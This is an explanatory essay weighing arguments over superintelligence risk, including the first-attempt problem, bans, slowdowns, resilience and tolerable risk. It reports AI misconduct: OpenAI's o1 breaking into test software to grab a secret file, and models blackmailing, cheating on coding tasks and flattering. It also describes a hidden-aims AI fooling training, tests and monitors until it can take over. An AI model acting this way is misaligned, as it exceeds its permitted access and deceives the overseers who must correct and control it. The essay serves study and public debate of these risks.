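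Yudkowsky and Soares base their case on a gap between two periods. Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. After it, a superintelligence would succeed if it tried to kill everyone, so it must never try. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but those ideas have to work on the first attempt after it.

An online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains the difficulty with an analogy, which a reader reproduced in the discussion of Boaz Barak's *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Suppose people are deciding whether to make their co-worker Bob dictator of the country, and they first make him mock dictator of a town. The townspeople could still beat him up and deny him the real job, so even a would-be tyrant would have good reason to behave.

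Such a test might reveal little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Bob is equally likely to be honest or a tyrant, and that an honest Bob passes 99 per cent of the time. If a tyrant passes half the time, a pass raises the chance that Bob is honest from 50 to 66 per cent. If a tyrant understands the test and passes 98 per cent of the time, a pass raises that chance to only 50.3 per cent.

Developers could try to trick an AI into believing it had a real chance to take over, or study its internal activity to predict what it would do. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that both methods rely on a theory of how the AI's mind works and how it will change as it becomes superintelligent, and that nobody can test this theory in the conditions that matter. They accept that engineers sometimes get things right on the first try, but only with a very good understanding of what they are doing. They think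 AI researchers are nowhere near that point.

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues that many of the faults people should worry about don't naturally appear in weaker systems, so researchers can't practise fixing them there. Rejecting systems that show dangerous patterns of thought may also hide those patterns. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at over 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively.

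Developers' limited control of present systems gives this argument some support. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* describes a hacking test in which a server that OpenAI's o1 model had to break into failed to start. The model got into the software running the test and used it to obtain the secret file directly. The memo also quotes Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, who wrote in 2023 that current alignment techniques "will not scale to superintelligence". This evidence shows that developers don't yet have methods that work well and only need to keep working, though it doesn't show that a superintelligence would want to take over.

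### Three grounds for refusing to build

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that control is impossible. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky as saying that when he calls something impossible, he only ever means "I can't see any way to do that", not that there is a mathematical proof of impossibility. Someone who holds this view can support building a superintelligence once the methods are good enough.

Yampolskiy holds that the control problem has no solution and that partial safety isn't enough. If he is right, people should not build a superintelligence at all, and more research won't change that. Yudkowsky objected to claims of this kind because they cover every possible design, so a single working design would refute them. The undecidability results don't prove that every possible design would fail.

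Yampolskiy also makes a more modest argument about the burden of proof. Computer scientists usually check that a problem isn't unsolvable before they invest in solving it, and he has found no rigorous argument that the problem of controlling a superintelligence can be solved. Even someone who doubts his stronger claim has good reason to demand evidence from those who want to build one.

The Superintelligence Statement, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg covered it the same day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). In *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories, including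 five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right.

| Position | Why not build now? | What would permit building? |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Nobody can test the methods where it matters | Much better methods and understanding |
| Yampolskiy | Nobody can ever fully control a superintelligence | Nothing |
| Superintelligence Statement | Scientists don't agree that it is safe, and the public hasn't consented | Scientific consensus and public support |

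The Statement doesn't specify how safe a superintelligence must be. Stuart Russell, who signed it, described it as a request for adequate safety measures and not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Another signatory, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". If scientists insisted on Bengio's standard, they might never agree that anyone had met it, in which case the prohibition would last as long as the one that follows from Yampolskiy's view.

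Public support is a separate requirement, so people could refuse a superintelligence even if every scientist thought it safe. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports a national US poll in which 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. The poll doesn't justify the conclusion by Max Tegmark, the institute's president, that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. A person can want more regulation and still want their country to get there first.

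### Whether gradual progress gives more chances

Barak, a computer scientist who works on safety at OpenAI, rejects the sharp line between before and after. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, he argues that AI systems improve continuously and will pass human ability in different skills at different times. He sees many possible failures between an AI that leaks private data and one that kills everyone. He also argues that as the dangers grow, people will have better AI to defend themselves with.

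In Barak's version of the story, there are many Bobs, who work as interns, then as managers, and perhaps later as real mayors and provincial governors. Disaster could arrive without warning only if all of them hid their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. Barak thinks people are much more likely to get many chances than one, though he accepts that they could explain away each failure and waste every chance.

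Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar argument in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They argue that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AI systems to have similarly limited power for a long time. They also point out that OpenAI made its models far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, observing problems and fixing them, without a general solution to alignment. The comparison with Microsoft is weaker than it looks because Microsoft consists of people who can quit, inform on it or go to prison, and who would die in any catastrophe that killed everyone.

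Yudkowsky replied to Barak that even with continuous progress, people at some point pass from failures they can learn from to conditions in which "failure kills the observer". A reader answered that a change of conditions need not matter much, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. But such a machine doesn't detect which country it is in, whereas an AI with hidden aims would have a reason to act differently once it could win.

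Another participant in the discussion stated the disagreement more precisely. Suppose AI systems can reliably hide their aims once they reach capability level X, but can't take over until a much higher level, Y. Researchers can then study systems with hidden aims only below X, while their methods have to work all the way up to Y. The systems they catch may also differ in important ways from the ones they miss.

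On this account, the number of generations in which a fault is visible matters more than the total number. Suppose a dangerous fault passes from each generation to the next, and developers have an even chance of finding and fixing it in each generation below X. Three such generations give them an 87.5 per cent chance of fixing it, and six give them about 98 per cent. Generations between X and Y do not improve that chance, however smoothly one follows another. The figures are too high if some fixes only teach the system to hide the fault.

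Barak finds it implausible that a system would wait for years so that a later model could take over, since it would have to care about little else and identify with its successors. A system might also act early, despite a poor chance of success, because it expected more capable rivals to appear. Its failure would warn people, provided they took the warning seriously.

Gradual progress could reduce the danger substantially without removing it. A commenter on *The Problem* thought that three years of working with near-human systems before they became obviously superintelligent would make a takeover seem about three times less likely. Reducing MIRI's 90 per cent by that factor would still leave a 30 per cent risk.

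### Predictions nobody can check

Barnett and colleagues mainly object that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no testable predictions about systems weaker than a superintelligence. They say millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model trained to sound friendly will sound friendly whatever its aims are. Barnett and colleagues think this reasoning would justify suspecting anyone of anything. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, they say, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

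People trust a friendly colleague not to poison them because they have met thousands of colleagues and hardly any were poisoners. Friendly behaviour can be good evidence when such experience supports it, but nobody has comparable experience with superintelligences.

Barnett and colleagues are more convincing when they examine the evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares do offer. Yudkowsky and Soares list blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and flattery by current models as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that these are all familiar human vices. If good behaviour in a weak model reveals little about a superintelligence, bad behaviour can't reveal much either, though it does reveal something, because developers were trying to prevent it.

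They also dispute a comparison between training and evolution. Natural selection made people enjoy sweet food because sweetness once indicated good nutrition, but people later invented junk food. Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection can change only genes, which hold none of what a person learns during life. Training adjusts every number in a neural network, so they argue it should shape a system's motives much more precisely. *The Problem* accepts that training is less haphazard than evolution, but argues that both tend to find simple solutions that work well enough and may stop working in new conditions. The fine-tuning experiments on insecure code suggest that training has strong effects, but not always the intended ones.

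An argument that nobody can test may still be correct, but it supports "we can't rule this out" much better than it supports a probability above 90 per cent. Harms says he and his colleagues at MIRI became so pessimistic because they searched for solutions for many years and found none. He thinks a non-expert who becomes equally pessimistic after reading one short book is making a mistake.

Someone can favor caution without being as confident as Yudkowsky and Soares. In a blog post named after their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the computer scientist Aaronson doubts that intelligence and goals are as independent in practice as they suppose. He also suspects that practical bottlenecks would slow an AI that tried to cover the earth with self-replicating machines. He still thinks that a reader who accepts only a quarter of the book should want governments to be more careful. In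 a reply to a commenter, he adds that Yudkowsky's early warnings may have backfired, because the attention they drew helped lead to the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI.

### Hurdles and safeguards

Estimates of the danger depend heavily on whether survival requires everything to go right or only one thing. Suppose it requires ten things, such as giving the system the right goal, preserving that goal when the system changes itself, and ensuring that its successors share it. If each has an independent 90 per cent chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

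Suppose instead that people have five safeguards, any one of which would prevent a disaster. If each fails half the time and the failures are independent, all five fail together only 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent, of the time. People are far safer with these safeguards than with the hurdles, even though each safeguard is much less reliable.

A shared flaw changes this result, as it did for groups of AI agents. If one flaw defeats all five safeguards in a fifth of cases, and in the other cases they fail independently as before, the chance that all of them fail is

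0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.22.

Adding five more safeguards of the same kind would lower this only to about 20 per cent, whereas reducing the shared flaw from a fifth of cases to a twentieth would lower it to 8 per cent. People with several weak safeguards should therefore look first for whatever could defeat them all. The first-attempt argument is about such a flaw, since a system that behaves well until it can win would get through training, testing and monitoring alike.

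Correlation between hurdles, by contrast, raises the chance of clearing them all. If the same skill helps developers clear all ten, those who clear the first will probably clear the rest, and the overall chance could be as high as 90 per cent.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog used the safeguard structure in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He named five things that could each prevent a catastrophe and estimated how likely each was to do so if the earlier ones had not.

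| What could prevent a catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds an AI that could seize power | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes it safe | 70% | 30% |
| Better alignment methods make it safe | 70% | 30% |
| People catch it misbehaving and shut it down | 60% | 40% |
| It tries but can't defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

Multiplying the last column gives a 2.6 per cent chance of catastrophe. Harms objects that this is a "multiple stage fallacy". People who split an event into many stages tend to give each a moderate probability, forget that there may be other routes to the same result, and revise their estimates too little after each stage. For example, if ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than they thought, so better methods are also more likely to fail. Raising the third failure rate from 30 to 60 per cent and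 the fourth from 40 to 70 per cent would increase the chance of catastrophe to about 9 per cent.

Harms shows that the same trick can produce pessimism. If someone divides the next century into years and casually puts the chance of surviving each one at 99 per cent, the chance of a catastrophe within the century comes to 63 per cent. This kind of arithmetic can show which assumption matters most, but it can't settle whether the danger is closer to 2.6 or 90 per cent. That depends mostly on how often the safeguards would fail together, which nobody has measured.

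### Slowing or halting development

Goertzel considers a halt "next to impossible by this point". He recalls that Yudkowsky visited his company, Webmind, as early as 2000 to try to persuade its staff to stop building AGI. He fears that alarm about AI would drive the work underground, where the least scrupulous people would do it, or lead to rules that put a small elite in control.

Even if Goertzel is right about this, a superintelligence would be no safer. Harms adds that people still control the world, and that it is "madness to pretend" otherwise. He predicts doom only if people go ahead with building a superintelligence, and his colleagues at MIRI hope for a global ban that lasts until alignment research can catch up. Part of their disagreement with Goertzel is about what a ban would do.

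In a simple model of a ban, researchers have a 10 per cent chance each year of learning to control a superintelligence, and a secret project has a 5 per cent chance each year of building an uncontrolled one. The ban ends well if control comes first, which happens about two times in three, since 10/(10 + 5) is two thirds. If the secret project's chance is 20 per cent a year, the ban ends well only about one time in three. If control is impossible, the ban can only delay the secret project, but at a 5 per cent chance each year the average delay would still be 20 years.

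A slowdown is less drastic, and in 2026 many people in the industry came to support one. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI's abilities might grow faster than anyone could understand or control them, and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they didn't ask for an immediate halt.

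On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that companies should pace the development of new models. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei warned rogue AI agents could take over the entire internet in as little as six months. Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed his position within nine hours.

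Under the plan described in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to do. Governments would then seek agreements with their rivals, starting with a ban on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and might make AI much safer.

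He also accepts a limit on how far democracies can slow down. If American companies are nine months ahead of their Chinese rivals, for example, they can spend up to nine months on safety before the rivals overtake them. David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that they were only seeking favourable regulation or trying to influence an election. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that there was no consensus in the wider industry either.

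Timing is another difficulty. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticises Amodei's earlier proposal to start with transparency laws and add binding rules once there is more evidence. That approach makes sense if governments have ten years, but Amodei expected powerful AI in one or two, so the evidence might arrive too late to use.

### Making society harder to hurt

People can also reduce the damage a hostile or badly designed system could do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They consider alignment only one of several defences, partly because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Even if one company aligned its system perfectly, other people could still misuse their own.

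Kapoor and colleagues criticise both AI executives and some of the industry's strongest opponents for assuming that a superintelligence would overcome every practical obstacle. That assumption makes slowing AI down look like the main way to stay safe. Kapoor and colleagues think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities. They accept that slowing down can give people valuable time, but want them to use it to reform institutions.

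Resilience lowers s, the chance that a system achieves its goal, even when people don't know what that goal is. If there is an even chance that the goal is bad, lowering s from 90 to 60 per cent reduces the risk of disaster from 45 to 30 per cent. Resilience also raises Y, the level of ability at which a takeover becomes possible, which gives people longer to find faults. But it doesn't make hidden faults easier to see, and an AI with hidden aims could wait longer before acting.

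Other changes may be lowering Y at the same time. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that AI is becoming part of the core functions of US critical infrastructure faster than people can guard against the risks. An AI that already runs the power grid doesn't have to break into it. Barak accepts that once AI models are deeply built into infrastructure, they could do enormous damage, possibly including human extinction, if they all turned malicious at once.

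Money for resilience is growing. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". Measures such as backups and manual controls seem worthwhile even to someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming, because they also help against accidents and ordinary attacks. They are much less reliable against a superintelligence that could find attacks nobody had thought of.

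Kapoor and colleagues' case is also strongest if progress towards superintelligence leaves institutions time to adapt. In their first tests, AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. But those tests covered the agents of 2026, and Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly.

### How much risk is tolerable

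The companies' recent statements are more about speed than acceptable risk. *Pacing the Frontier* doesn't name a probability of disaster at which work should stop, and the measures ABC News describes in Amodei's plan are inspections, tests and speed limits. MIRI's memo says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also voiced support for a coordinated halt, but a company can support a halt that everyone joins and still keep building while others do.

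One staff member, Barak, hoped in 2025 that by the time society relies heavily on AI models, people would have strong ways to measure, monitor and predict the range of risks from them. This is a much weaker requirement than a guarantee, and weaker than Microsoft AI's demand for permanent containment and alignment.

Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, told the Associated Press that people tolerate significant AI failures but not airline crashes. He suggested judging AI companies like airlines, by how long they have gone without a crash. But airlines can measure their safety over millions of flights, while a long record without human extinction would show very little, because nobody would be alive to see a record that included one.

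People who disagree about the odds can agree that the risk is too high. Bentham's Bulldog estimated a 2.6 per cent chance that AI kills everyone, and he considers even that risk insane. But he doesn't support what he takes to be the book's conclusion, that people should just try to ban superintelligence and treat everything else as futile. He wants much more alignment research and more action to reduce the risk. Harms replies that MIRI wants this research too, and that they disagree about whether it can succeed without a hard stop.

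Part of this dispute is factual. A review published by Lawfare identifies three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. Even one expert can give different estimates of the risk. *The Problem* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying that he would tell governments there was a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and also as saying that he actually thought the existential threat was above 50 per cent.

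People also have to compare the risk of building with what would happen otherwise. Suppose a superintelligence built without steering would cause a disaster 40 per cent of the time, and partial steering would cut that to 20 per cent. A ban would prevent the disaster unless somebody broke the ban, and they might use no steering at all.

| Chance that somebody breaks the ban | Risk under the ban | Risk of building now with steering |
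|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 20% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 80% | 32% | 20% |

If steering removes half the risk, building now is safer than a ban only if somebody is more likely than not to break the ban. If steering removes three quarters of the risk, building is safer whenever that chance is above 25 per cent. Better steering can therefore make building safer even when a ban is more likely to hold.

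People could also continue steering research during a ban and publish the results. If those who broke the ban used the same methods, the risk under the ban would be lower than 20 per cent in every row, and the ban would always be better on risk alone. Goertzel's case against a ban therefore depends on his claim that the people who broke it would be the least careful. People can investigate that claim without understanding a superintelligence.

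The decision also depends on how people weigh the risks against the benefits, which facts alone can't settle. Someone who expects a superintelligence to cure most diseases will see every year of delay as a serious loss, and a seriously ill person might accept a risk that a healthy one would refuse. But nobody can accept a risk of human extinction only for themselves, as patients normally can with a dangerous treatment. That is a good reason to take the Statement's demand for public consent seriously, even if scientists eventually agree on how large the risk is.
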